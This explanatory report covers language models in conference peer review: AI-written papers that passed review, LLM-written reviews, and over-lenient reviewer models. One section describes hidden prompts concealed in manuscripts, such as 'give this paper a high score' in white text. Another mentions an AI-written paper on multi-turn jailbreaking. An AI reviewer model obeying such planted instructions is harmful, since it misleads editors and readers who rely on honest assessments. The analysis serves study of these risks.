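# AI-written papers that passed peer review, machine-written reviews and hidden prompts aimed at reviewer models

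## How conference peer review works and where language models enter it

In peer review, researchers judge work from their own field before a conference or journal publishes it. Large language models (LLMs), systems trained on text that write and analyse text on request, have recently begun to affect this process in several ways. In 2025 an AI-written paper, whose idea, experiments and text all came from an AI system, passed review at a machine-learning workshop. The same year, readers found preprints (drafts that researchers post online, usually before any review) with hidden instructions telling LLMs to praise them. Later measurements showed that LLMs had written a large share of the reviews at some conferences. These developments raise the questions of how well a good review or an acceptance still indicates that research is sound, and how easily someone can get one for unsound research.

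This report is mostly about conference peer review. In computer science, a conference paper is usually the final publication, while in other sciences a conference talk is a step towards a journal article. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that reviewers read the full paper, not just an abstract, and that researchers often rank the leading conferences level with journals or above them. Three conferences recur in this report: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, formerly NIPS).

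### From submission to decision

For ICLR 2027, for example, the call for papers requires authors to submit an abstract by 18 September 2026 and the paper a week later. The main text may run to nine pages. Appendices have no page limit, but the ICLR author guidelines do not require reviewers to read them, so a proof or experimental detail there may get no scrutiny. Review is double blind, which means authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. The organisers also issue desk rejections, which remove submissions for breaking the rules without reviewers judging their merit.

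The organisers then assign each remaining paper to several reviewers, usually three or four, who may not know its subject well. One ICLR 2027 author, Artur Chakhvadze, posted a review in which the reviewer admitted lacking the background to assess his paper. Chakhvadze approved of the reviewer's honesty. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 included his post among other complaints in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a round-up of social-media posts that doesn't measure how common such cases are.

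Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives the paper a numerical score. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024), a set of slides by one of the 2014 program chairs, shows part of the scale NeurIPS used that year. A 3 meant a clear rejection, and a 2 meant the reviewer would fight for rejection. A reviewer who gave a 1 declared the paper trivial, wrong or already known, and threatened to stop reviewing for the conference if it was accepted.

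At ICLR 2027, authors see their reviews on 5 November and have until 18 November to respond. During this rebuttal stage, they can also revise the paper, and reviewers can change their scores. The reviewers then confer with an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, checks the quality of the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs and program chairs decide the hard cases, and authors hear the result on 16 December. ICLR publishes the reviews and the authors' names even for rejected papers.

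Scores guide this decision but don't determine it. In Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics*, an unofficial count from the public record, accepted papers averaged 5.39 and rejected ones 3.96, but one accepted paper averaged 2.5 and one rejected paper averaged 7. ICLR 2026 was unusual, though, because someone leaked the identities of authors and reviewers during the discussion. The organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttal, and newly assigned area chairs had to estimate where each discussion would have ended.

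When ICLR's program chairs explained their submission policies in September 2026, they distinguished between a paper's correctness (whether convincing evidence supports its main claims) and its significance (whether the finding is new, unexpected and important). They called correctness mostly objective, though checking it can take a huge amount of work, and significance entirely subjective. The decision to accept a paper combines both judgments, so a conference may reject a correct paper because reviewers find it dull, or accept one because of an exciting claim that nobody had time to check.

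All of this describes the main track. Most large conferences also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme, each with its own organisers and reviewers. ICLR gives the last two of its five days to them. Workshops are meant to get people talking about work in progress. They commonly accept a larger share of submissions than the main track does, although the share varies a lot between workshops. ICLR's guidelines treat workshops as venues without published proceedings, and authors may present a paper at one and later submit it to the main conference. The AI-written paper of 2025 passed review at a workshop, which is therefore a real hurdle but a smaller one than main-track review.

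### The load on reviewers

In its retrospective on the 2026 process, ICLR reported 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four per reviewer. The organisers desk-rejected 779 papers, and authors withdrew 5,042. The conference accepted 5,355, which is 27.4% of valid submissions but about 39% of those that reached a decision. ICML 2026 had more submissions (24,661) but slightly fewer reviewers (17,886), and accepted 26.6%. Its 1,728 area chairs averaged about 14 papers each. One of them wrote in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* about having 16, more than at any conference in earlier years, and finding the work hard to fit around a day job.

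Submissions to ICML almost quadrupled in three years, from 6,538 in 2023. Submissions to ICLR grew by about two-thirds between 2025 and 2026. Preprints have increased too. arXiv, the main repository for them, received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, according to The Insider. Since October, it has limited each submitter to two a month.

LLMs explain only part of this. ICLR's chairs point out that much of the growth came before AI tools could contribute substantially to research. They think the problem is that newcomers now far outnumber the experts needed to review papers. The information scientist Nitin Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the work, almost always unpaid.

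Conferences have responded by requiring authors to review. A reciprocal reviewer is an author who must review other submissions as a condition of submitting. At ICLR 2027, anyone with three or more papers must review at least six, and every submission needs one qualified author who signs up for at least three reviews. Papers with no qualified author are exempt. This is a large loophole, since about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no reciprocal reviewer among their authors. For 2027, the chairs limit each author to one paper without a reciprocal reviewer and 20 papers in total.

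A reviewer with six papers, a deadline and no pay has an obvious reason to want help.

### Where language models come in

LLMs can enter the process when the manuscript is written, whether the author uses one to fix the grammar or leaves the whole project to an AI system. ICLR's chairs complain about "paper-shaped objects", manuscripts that look like research but whose main claims the submitter can neither understand nor verify. Their call for papers also tells first-time submitters that no current AI agent can produce a typical ICLR paper on its own. Since that statement is advice to newcomers rather than a measurement, the AI-written papers that have passed review are better evidence of what agents can do.

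Language models can also enter when the review is written. A review is LLM-assisted if the reviewer reads the paper, forms a view and asks an LLM to tidy the English, and LLM-written if the reviewer uploads the paper and pastes the LLM's answer into the form. Conferences try to reserve judgement of the paper for the human reviewer. ICML 2026 had two policies. One banned LLMs from reviewing altogether, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses, suggest points for the review or draft it. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who take such help to disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote unaided.

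Sometimes the organisers themselves use an LLM to review papers. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers at least two human reviews and one from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5, as Verma describes. A reviewer model is an LLM that reviews papers, whether a conference or an individual reviewer uses it.

The third way language models enter peer review is through hidden prompts, which are instructions to a reviewer model concealed in a manuscript. This depends on the second way, since the instructions have no effect if only people read the paper. An author might add a sentence such as "give this paper a high score" in white letters on a white page, or in type too small to notice. A human reader would miss it, but software that extracts the file's text picks up the characters whatever their colour or size, and the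 LLM receives them with the rest of the paper.

An LLM reviewing a paper may obey an instruction planted in it, a trick known as prompt injection. A human referee would know that the instruction came from the author and that the editor would not want anyone to follow it. An LLM, however, receives the reviewer's request and the paper as one long run of text. Its training has taught it to follow instructions in such text, and it must infer from wording, position and formatting which ones come from its user and which are part of the paper. Developers mark the boundaries and train their models to respect them, but this learned tendency can fail, especially when the planted instruction resembles something the user might have asked for. Prompt injection works the same way on models that read e-mails or web pages. Organisers can also use it, as ICML 2026 did when it planted hidden prompts to catch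 reviewers who broke the rules by giving papers to an LLM.

### Who relies on a review

A review-based signal is a review score or an acceptance that somebody uses as evidence of quality. Researchers use these signals to choose what to read, because they cannot read everything. ICLR's chairs also list people outside the field, who make policy or business decisions on findings they cannot check, and institutions that award jobs, tenure, grants and computing time. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* reported that in March 2026, during a dispute over US sanctions, the China Association for Science and Technology announced that it would no longer recognise NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations. The announcement implies that such papers would otherwise count.

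Developers of AI research systems are newer users of peer review. They can ask experts or a reviewer model to score a system's papers, and treat the scores as a measure of how good the system is. They can also train the system to earn higher scores. A reader who trusts one bad acceptance is wrong about only one paper, but rewarding a flaw thousands of times in training teaches the system to repeat it.

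Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Review scores track soundness, to the extent that they do, partly because sound work has been one of the more practical ways to get a good score. When an easier way appears, the people who most want a good score will take it, and scores will come to reflect the effort put into getting them. In one small example, ICLR's chairs cap papers that have no qualified reviewer among the authors, and they concede that this rule gives qualified people a reason to sell or trade their names as "gift" co-authors.

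The problem is also much older than LLMs. Xinqu Zhang and Peng Wang studied Chinese universities where each layer of administration tightened the publication quota set by the layer above. Some junior scientists told them that they had "no choice" but to falsify data or hire ghostwriters, according to The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs*. Such interviews show that quotas can push researchers into misconduct, but not how often this happens.

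### How much committees disagreed before LLMs

Reviewers did not reliably tell good papers from bad even before LLMs, so LLMs should be measured against that imperfect baseline. NeurIPS tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, by sending some submissions to two committees that worked independently.

In 2014 the test covered 166 papers. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%. Disagreement was higher among accepted papers. One committee accepted 43 and the other 44, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees choosing that many papers at random would have agreed on about 11 acceptances instead of 22, so reviewers were detecting something, but with a great deal of noise.

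By 2021 the conference was about five times larger, and the organisers had two committees review 882 of the 8,765 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. NeurIPS (2021) reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of the duplicated papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, estimate that a rerun would again change about half of the accepted list. The committees agreed fairly well on what to reject but hardly at all on which papers were the best. NeurIPS found that their disagreement rate was 35% lower than random decisions would give at the same acceptance rate, but it would be only 3% lower at a much stricter conference that accepted only the papers recommended for a talk or a spotlight.

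These experiments measure consistency rather than correctness, since two committees can agree on a paper and both miss the same error. The reasons for their disagreements are more informative about soundness. When NeurIPS asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which their committees had differed, many cases were borderline or involved experts with different views. In others, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws after one committee had been ready to accept them.

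## Three views of what these events show

People arguing about the events of 2025 disagree about how peer review has changed since LLMs arrived, though few claim that it worked well before. Pessimists think that an acceptance no longer certifies quality. Defenders of expert review think the events exposed a lenient workshop and some careless people in a system that was always noisy. They think experts with enough time can still tell strong work from weak. Reformers blame overload and concealment, and think LLM reviews could be better than those by tired humans if journals and conferences use them openly and test them.

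### Acceptance no longer certifies quality

The computer scientist Ben Recht is one of the pessimists. After ICML's program chairs caught reviewers using LLMs against the rules in 2026, they warned that without trust the field's systems would soon become meaningless. In *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, Recht replied that they were already meaningless. He described acceptance as a random draw that lets 20–25% of papers onto their authors' CVs. "Random" is an exaggeration, at least for earlier years, since the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 agreed on about twice as many acceptances as chance would give. But pessimists need only show that the link between acceptance and quality is weakening.

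A polished manuscript used to take weeks of work by someone who knew the field, so a reviewer could infer something about the author from the polish. An LLM can now produce that polish in minutes, but checking the substance still takes a human as long as before. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes an analysis of over two million preprints, published in *Science*, in which authors who appeared to use AI raised their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field. Some of that increase is harmless, because LLMs help scientists who don't write easily in English.

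The editors of the management journal *Organization Science* saw the effect in their own submissions. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues ran 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 through Pangram, a detector that estimates how much of a text an LLM wrote. Submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The fastest-growing group was manuscripts with AI scores above 70%, according to Cohen in *AI is flooding peer review*. Manuscripts with higher AI scores had more jargon and were less readable, but they also had less hedging and were more specific. The editors warned that journals cannot sustain the strain.

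Peer review also depends on reviewers using their own judgement. Giovanni Tripepi, an epidemiologist at Italy's National Research Council, told TecnoAndroid that a journal had sent him two identical reviews of one paper. He concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI system, and complained. The editor discarded the reviews and looked for new reviewers. This is a single case, but it shows that when two reviewers paste from the same model, a paper may get only one chance of having an error caught instead of two.

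When reviewers delegate to an LLM, authors can also give it instructions directly. The more reviewers upload papers to an LLM, the more likely a hidden prompt is to work. These problems reinforce each other, because more manuscripts mean more tired reviewers, who delegate more, which gives weak or manipulative manuscripts a better chance of acceptance.

### Experts can still tell strong work from weak

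Defenders of expert review first point out that the AI Scientist-v2 paper passed review at a workshop, which is weak evidence of how AI-written papers would fare in the main track.

Another view is that LLM-written reviews are misconduct by individuals. ICML's chairs treated them this way when they rejected papers by reviewers who had agreed to a rule and then broken it. In a statement that Recht quotes, the chairs wrote that "the thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other". On this view, the problem is the people who break that trust, and the institution can deal with them.

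The *Organization Science* figures also support this view. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that editors rejected most of the new AI-heavy submissions, many of them at the first screening, and that manuscripts with very low AI scores were the most likely to end up in any journal. The peer-review newsletter Scalene concluded that "the system is catching these papers", but added that the burden on editors and reviewers is growing. Still, rejection rates don't show whether editors rejected the papers for bad science. They may have only disliked the prose, and then a better-written paper with the same flaws would get further.

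An AI-written paper that passes review doesn't have to count as a failure. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* now receives papers written mostly or entirely by LLMs. One of the journal's editors asks in Delo's *Strokovna revija* why it should reject such a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the standard. By that test, the workshop's decision was a mistake only if the paper was below standard.

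Part of the case for expert reviewers concerns the purpose of a reviewer. Times Higher Education's *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review* argues that a peer knows the field's current disputes and cares whether a finding is true. Authors can question and persuade a human reviewer, whereas an LLM has no stake in the answer and can't be embarrassed by getting it wrong. This is a good argument for keeping an accountable person in charge of the decision, but it doesn't show that experts find more errors than an LLM.

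### The fault lies in overload and concealment

Reformers agree that expert attention is valuable and point out that it is scarce. Bruno (2026), in *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review*, calls peer review broken because journals have too few reviewers for the manuscripts they receive. Charlotte Beaudart, a biomedical researcher in Namur, told TecnoAndroid that she gets up to about twenty review invitations a day and declines as many as 90% of them.

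Secrecy makes matters worse, because neither editors nor authors can allow for an LLM's weaknesses if they don't know that it wrote the review. Hong worries in *My paper was probably reviewed by AI* that undisclosed, substandard automation will devalue peer review. He proposes disclosing AI use and keeping AI in a strictly secondary role.

Others would go further. Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, argues that the fair comparison for an LLM is the median reviewer, who is overburdened and unpaid (reported in Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). The editor of Scalene (2025) expected AI-assisted reviews to become better, quicker and more constructive than the average human review.

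AAAI's GPT-5 reviewing system is the largest example of open use so far. Verma writes that the system finished all its reviews in under 24 hours. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions, but thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor problems.

Verma himself is wary of letting models decide which papers to accept. He asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics meeting, using the field's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all the papers. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. He suspects that training makes models too lenient for the job. His prompts gave no target acceptance rate, so a better prompt might have helped, but the result shows why reformers need to insist that models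 be tested, since a model can make useful criticisms of a paper and still recommend accepting it.

### A comparison with well-paid experts

Bloom had proposed asking researchers and editors to compare human and AI reviews of the same papers. In October 2026, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University did something close to this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, but with human reviewers who were not rushed. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service run by King's institute for academics who want comments on a draft before sending it to a journal. Experts in the field choose the reviewers, who are paid well to read the whole anonymised manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review high or very high in quality.

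This made the study a hard test of the claim that experts do well under good conditions. King told Times Higher Education (*AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*) that he and Worthington had expected to find good justification for human reviewing.

The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the anonymised paper and the human reviewers' instructions, but no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for the task and web search, which it used about 12 times per review.

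OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews in pairs. It first decided, from the paper alone, which of seven areas applied, so that a review of a paper without figures would not lose marks for not discussing them. It ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and rated each from 0 to 10. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same review won both times.

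GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in all 134 pairs. Three former editors of leading journals judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing that an AI had written one review in each, and they picked Claude's in 26 of 30 judgements. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third the rate of the other reviews and had no fabricated sources.

The editors' 87% is the more persuasive figure, since an LLM judge may favor LLM-written prose. But it covers only ten papers, and three opinions on the same pair are not independent tests. King and Worthington cite earlier comparisons with mixed results. In one, of 119 *BMJ Open* articles, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, of 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

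### What the critics say

The political scientist Paul Musgrave thinks the study claims too much from a small and limited sample. He also objects that the judges ranked the reviews without seeing the papers, so they may have rewarded a review's form instead of its scholarship. He finds no test that separates the two.

King and Worthington's checks partly address this. When they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, Claude's reviews still won. Turner notes that Claude's lead also held among reviews of similar length. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when King and Worthington gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscripts, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs and never preferred the human one in both presentation orders. These checks make style an unlikely explanation for the whole gap, though the manuscript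 check again relied on an LLM's judgement.

Musgrave's complaint about the scoring is harder to answer. The judges scored reviews against a list of areas, which favours a reviewer who covers everything. He thinks the best human reviewers instead find the few points that matter and work through them. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects related objections from Per Engzell, Lauren Donohue and others. They found that an LLM had drawn up the areas, and that nobody had measured how well these matched the ones humans would choose. The papers were almost all quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. Erz credits King and Worthington with consulting experts about the areas and running many other checks. He also thinks LLMs are excellent reviewers and uses one on his own drafts, but he doesn't think it follows that humans should stop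 reviewing.

The study's scope matters more when the question is whether to trust an acceptance. The service tells its reviewers not to worry about whether a paper suits a particular journal, so the experiment compared advice to authors, not publication decisions. King and Worthington did not measure whether the advice led to better papers. The authors in their study wanted help with a draft and expected a human reader, so they had little reason to plant hidden prompts. An LLM might do worse when authors try to fool it.

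That limitation affects King and Worthington's proposal, in which a journal would publish an official review prompt and authors would submit their paper with the resulting AI review and their answer to it. Authors could revise until the AI review was favourable, which might fix real faults or only teach them what the model rates highly. As Turner describes the proposal, the editor could also run a second AI review with a private prompt and call in humans for hard cases. The private prompt makes gaming harder, although an author who practises on the same underlying model may still learn what it rates highly.

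Another worry is that even accurate LLM reviewers could harm science if every journal consults the same few models. King asked Times Higher Education, "should OpenAI and Anthropic be deciding what's good science?" The paper itself warns that AI reviews could push science towards conventional ideas, and Nesseler raises the same concern in *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*. Musgrave describes a more political version, in which whoever writes the prompts locks in the views that now dominate a discipline.

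### Where the views overlap

Many people hold parts of more than one view. Recht is a pessimist who also thinks conference reviewing was bad all along. Hong shares the pessimists' alarm and the reformers' wish for disclosure. Turner would let LLMs help authors improve their papers, but wants an accountable person to decide what a journal publishes.

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes a similar division. Authors would submit a short brief and a detailed appendix. Humans would judge from the brief whether the work is worth pursuing, and machines would verify the appendix, partly by re-running the analyses. A paper would have to pass both. Kostakos admits that nothing would stop a reviewer from feeding the brief to an LLM, but thinks people are more likely to read something short themselves.

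The views can also be right at different times. Someone might agree that in 2025 a lenient workshop let one AI-written paper through while editors elsewhere caught most of the weak ones, and still expect acceptance to mean very little by 2027. That could happen if AI systems keep writing better papers while the number of careful reviewers stays about the same. Reformers might instead expect reviewer models to improve quickly enough to keep up.

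### Six questions in dispute

How much of each view survives depends on the answers to these questions:

1. How high was the bar that AI-written papers cleared? The lower it was, the less their success says about peer review in general.
2. How many reviews lack human judgement? An LLM that tidies a reviewer's English does much less harm than one that supplies the opinion.
3. Does this change decisions? Area chairs might discount empty reviews, or inflated scores might carry papers over the line. Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on reviewers' LLM use at ICML 2026.
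4. Are hidden prompts common, wrong and effective? Some authors have defended theirs as traps for reviewers who break the rules.
5. Do detection and sanctions work? If they do, conferences can handle LLM-written reviews as ordinary misconduct. If reviewers can easily evade them, or if they punish innocent people, the case for allowing open use gets stronger.
6. How much do reviewers miss? An LLM that overlooks an error does less damage to the system if the human it replaced would have overlooked it too.

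## The AI-written papers that passed review

The best-documented AI-written paper to pass review came from the AI Scientist-v2, a system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with researchers at the University of British Columbia and the University of Oxford. In early 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (Sakana AI, 2025) announced the result. Yamada, Lange and colleagues followed in April 2025 with a technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2*, and Lu, Lu and colleagues published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* in *Nature* in March 2026. The three accounts agree on the outcome but describe the human role somewhat differently, which affects how impressive the result is.

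### From an idea to a manuscript

The AI Scientist-v2 is a program that calls several LLMs in turn. For the ICLR experiment, its operators gave it the workshop's theme. An LLM then proposed research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a list of planned experiments. It also searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, so it could drop ideas too close to published work.

The AI Scientist then runs experiments. Its first version needed people to write starting code for every new topic, and it built each experiment directly on the previous one. Version 2 writes its own code and runs a tree search, in which each node is one attempt at an experiment. An LLM writes a plan and code, and the program runs the code. If the code crashes, the program marks the node as buggy. If it works, the program plots the results, and a model that can read images checks the plots. The program also marks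 the node as buggy if a plot is misleading or unlabelled.

The program then extends several nodes in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise, it picks the working node that an LLM rates most promising and tries to improve it. This lets the program abandon an approach that isn't working and go back to an earlier attempt.

The search has four stages. The system first gets a basic version running, then adjusts settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets. In the third stage it carries out the research it planned, and in the fourth it removes parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributes. An LLM chooses the best node at the end of each stage, and the next stage starts from that node. Because the best-looking result is sometimes due to luck, the system also repeats selected experiments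 with different random seeds and reports the average and the spread.

Finally, an LLM writes the paper from a summary of the experimental record and revises it after automatic checks of the figures, captions and length. Lu and colleagues report that the whole process takes from several hours to more than 15. The setup they describe uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write code. Anthropic released that model in May 2025, after the workshop, so the accepted paper must have come from older models.

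### What people chose

Sakana AI's announcement says that people "merely" supplied the broad topic and picked three papers to submit. No one edited the ideas, code, results or text. But people did a lot of picking. The long version of the *Nature* paper, by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, gives the number of candidates behind each submission:

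| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiments | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation (passed) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Label noise and calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The three submissions came from 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. The technical report puts the number of ideas much lower, at two batches of about 20 each.

The accounts also differ on how people chose which manuscripts to submit. In the technical report, Yamada and colleagues write that they inspected the manuscripts for each idea and submitted the best one, judging by coherence and scientific quality. The *Nature* paper lists fit with the workshop's theme, code that ran and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. That sounds more like a check for defects than a judgement of quality. Even so, only someone who knows the field can tell whether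 an experiment tests its hypothesis, and a system running without supervision would also have submitted the manuscripts that failed.

The developers reply that the accepted paper would have existed without any filtering, along with many worse ones. They compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready to send out. This is a fair answer to who wrote the paper, but it doesn't show how often the system writes an acceptable one. The developers acknowledge in the technical report that they aimed to get at least one paper through review, not to measure a success rate. Reviewers saw three of the 37 write-ups and turned down two, so the number that would have passed could be anywhere from 1 to 35.

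### The agreement with the workshop

The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects cases where deep learning disappoints in practice and welcomes negative results. The developers got permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and the University of British Columbia's ethics board. They agreed with the organisers to submit only three papers, so as not to overburden the reviewers. They also agreed to withdraw all three after review, whatever the scores, because researchers had not yet settled whether fully AI-generated work belongs in the scientific record and the developers did not want to set a precedent.

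The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. It's unclear whether this raised or lowered the scores. Reviewers who were warned may have looked harder for mistakes, but the people most hostile to AI-written papers may have opted out.

The paper on compositional regularisation scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33. That put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, or about 19th of 43. Lu and colleagues give the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, which would be about 30 papers, so this one ranked well above the cutoff.

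The manuscript never got a final decision, though. Normally the organisers would have weighed the reviews in a meta-review and decided whether to accept it, but they skipped this step because they knew the developers would withdraw it. Sakana AI acknowledged that a meta-reviewer could in theory have rejected it, while the *Nature* paper reports that the organisers would "in all likelihood" have accepted it. The *Nature* abstract accurately says that the manuscript passed the first round of peer review, but one of the paper's captions goes a little too far in calling it "accepted".

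### The paper that passed

The paper is called "Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization". Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as when someone who can add and multiply works out an expression they have never seen. Neural networks often do badly at this.

The AI Scientist proposed changing how the network trains. A network normally learns by reducing its error on the task. The paper adds a penalty, also to be reduced, that grows when the network's internal representation changes a lot from one step of the input to the next. The hypothesis was that smoother representations would make the network better at combining parts. The system tested this on made-up arithmetic expressions with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time.

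The penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made learning worse. The network had more trouble with more complex expressions, with or without the penalty. The paper concluded that the penalty may conflict with the network's main task and recommended trying other methods.

The original idea included two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, real translation data and a comparison with rival methods, but the paper used only short synthetic expressions.

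The developers found several problems when they reviewed the paper and its code. The most serious was that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the code had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates. A test of generalisation needs examples that the network hasn't seen, so the overlap undermines even a negative result. If the penalty had improved accuracy by ten percentage points on new expressions and made no difference on repeated ones, the overall score would have risen by only about four points, which would be easy to dismiss as noise.

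The paper was also misleading about its method. The penalty applied to the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual symbols, but readers would think it applied to the LSTM's hidden state, the running summary that the network updates as it reads. The difference matters because a symbol's embedding is normally the same wherever the symbol occurs, so the penalty mostly makes the embeddings of different symbols more alike. It's difficult to see why that would teach a network to combine symbols, and the paper gave no clear reason.

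The paper also had smaller mistakes. One caption misdescribed a graph of the validation loss. The text contradicted another figure, in which a model with an attention mechanism clearly outperformed the plain LSTM. That model's reported accuracy of 100% was mostly due to the task being easy, and its accuracy fell sharply when the developers made the task harder. The paper cited a 2016 textbook as the source of the LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997.

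The reviewers asked for a better explanation of why the penalty should help, and for tests on other tasks and other kinds of network. But one of the two published reviews describes the penalty as acting on the hidden state, which is exactly the misunderstanding the developers feared. That reviewer gave the 7 and reported being confident in the assessment. The other published review came from someone who ticked a box saying they had quite likely missed central parts of the paper. Neither review mentions the overlap between training and test data, nor does the developers' summary of all three reviews. Reviewers could hardly have found the overlap from a four-page paper without examining the code.

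The developers called the paper a borderline accept for a workshop and concluded that none of the three submissions was good enough for ICLR's main track. This modest assessment is easier to believe because they had an interest in a favourable one.

### How much one success in three shows

One acceptance in three submissions shows that an AI-written paper can pass workshop review, but it is weak evidence of how often the system's papers would pass. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. That interval also assumes that the three papers were a random sample of the system's work, whereas they were its developers' favourites.

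The workshop accepted 70% of papers. If it had chosen them by lottery, the chance of rejecting all three of The AI Scientist's papers would have been 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so at least one would have got in about 97% of the time. Real reviewing isn't a lottery, but three average submissions would have had much the same chance. The AI Scientist's papers did slightly worse than average, but three average papers would get one acceptance or none about 22% of the time, so the shortfall could easily be bad luck.

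By the same arithmetic, submitting more papers raises the chance that at least one is accepted. The two-committee experiment at NeurIPS 2021 gives a rough estimate of how often a weak paper is accepted by luck. In the counts that Yamada and colleagues use, one committee rejected 558 papers and the other accepted 96 of them, or 17%. Someone who submitted ten different papers of that kind would have about an 85% chance of at least one acceptance. Resubmitting a single paper ten times would work less well, because the 17% is an average over papers that nearly got in and papers with almost no chance, and a paper that keeps getting rejected is probably one of the latter.

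AI-written papers may do worse than that in a main track. But even if each had only a 5% chance of acceptance, an author who submitted 20, the most that ICLR allows for 2027, would get at least one accepted about 64% of the time. The papers wouldn't cost much to produce. The earlier version of the AI Scientist, which worked from human-written code, produced papers for about $10 to $15 each. ICLR's reviewing duties and its cap on papers without a qualified reviewer are a bigger obstacle than the price.

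Unless developers disclose how many AI-written papers they submitted for review, readers can't tell whether the system is capable or the developers just submitted enough papers for one to pass. Sakana AI deserves credit for reporting the two submissions that failed.

### Zochi and the main track

A paper by Zochi, a system from the company Intology, passed a more selective review. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual meeting is the leading conference on language processing, accepted it for the main proceedings in 2025. ACL had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before. Intology reported a meta-review score of 4, which it said placed the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions, in an announcement reproduced in the LessWrong post *zochi publishes a paper*. The paper is about using several turns of conversation to get LLMs to answer requests they are trained to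 refuse.

The announcement calls Zochi the first AI system to "independently" pass review at a conference of this rank. It also reports that people gave Zochi the general area of research, made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected minor errors in the writing. They checked all the results and code before submitting, and answered the reviewers without using Zochi.

The checking and the replies to reviewers matter more than the figures. Sakana AI's team found by checking its code that more than half of its test data was contaminated, and people who do this before submission can hold back a paper with a similar flaw. Good replies may also have raised the Zochi paper's scores. The ACL acceptance therefore shows what Zochi could do with competent people defending its work.

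People may also have influenced the research at an earlier stage. ICLR workshops had accepted a preliminary version of the same paper, and Yamada and colleagues write that Zochi's workshop papers involved substantial human intervention, including steering the experiments. They were describing a competitor, and Intology says its newer system did the ACL research without human involvement until the manuscript stage. Even so, some of the earlier guidance could have carried over into the ACL paper. Neither Zochi nor the system behind the next example is openly available, so outsiders can't check.

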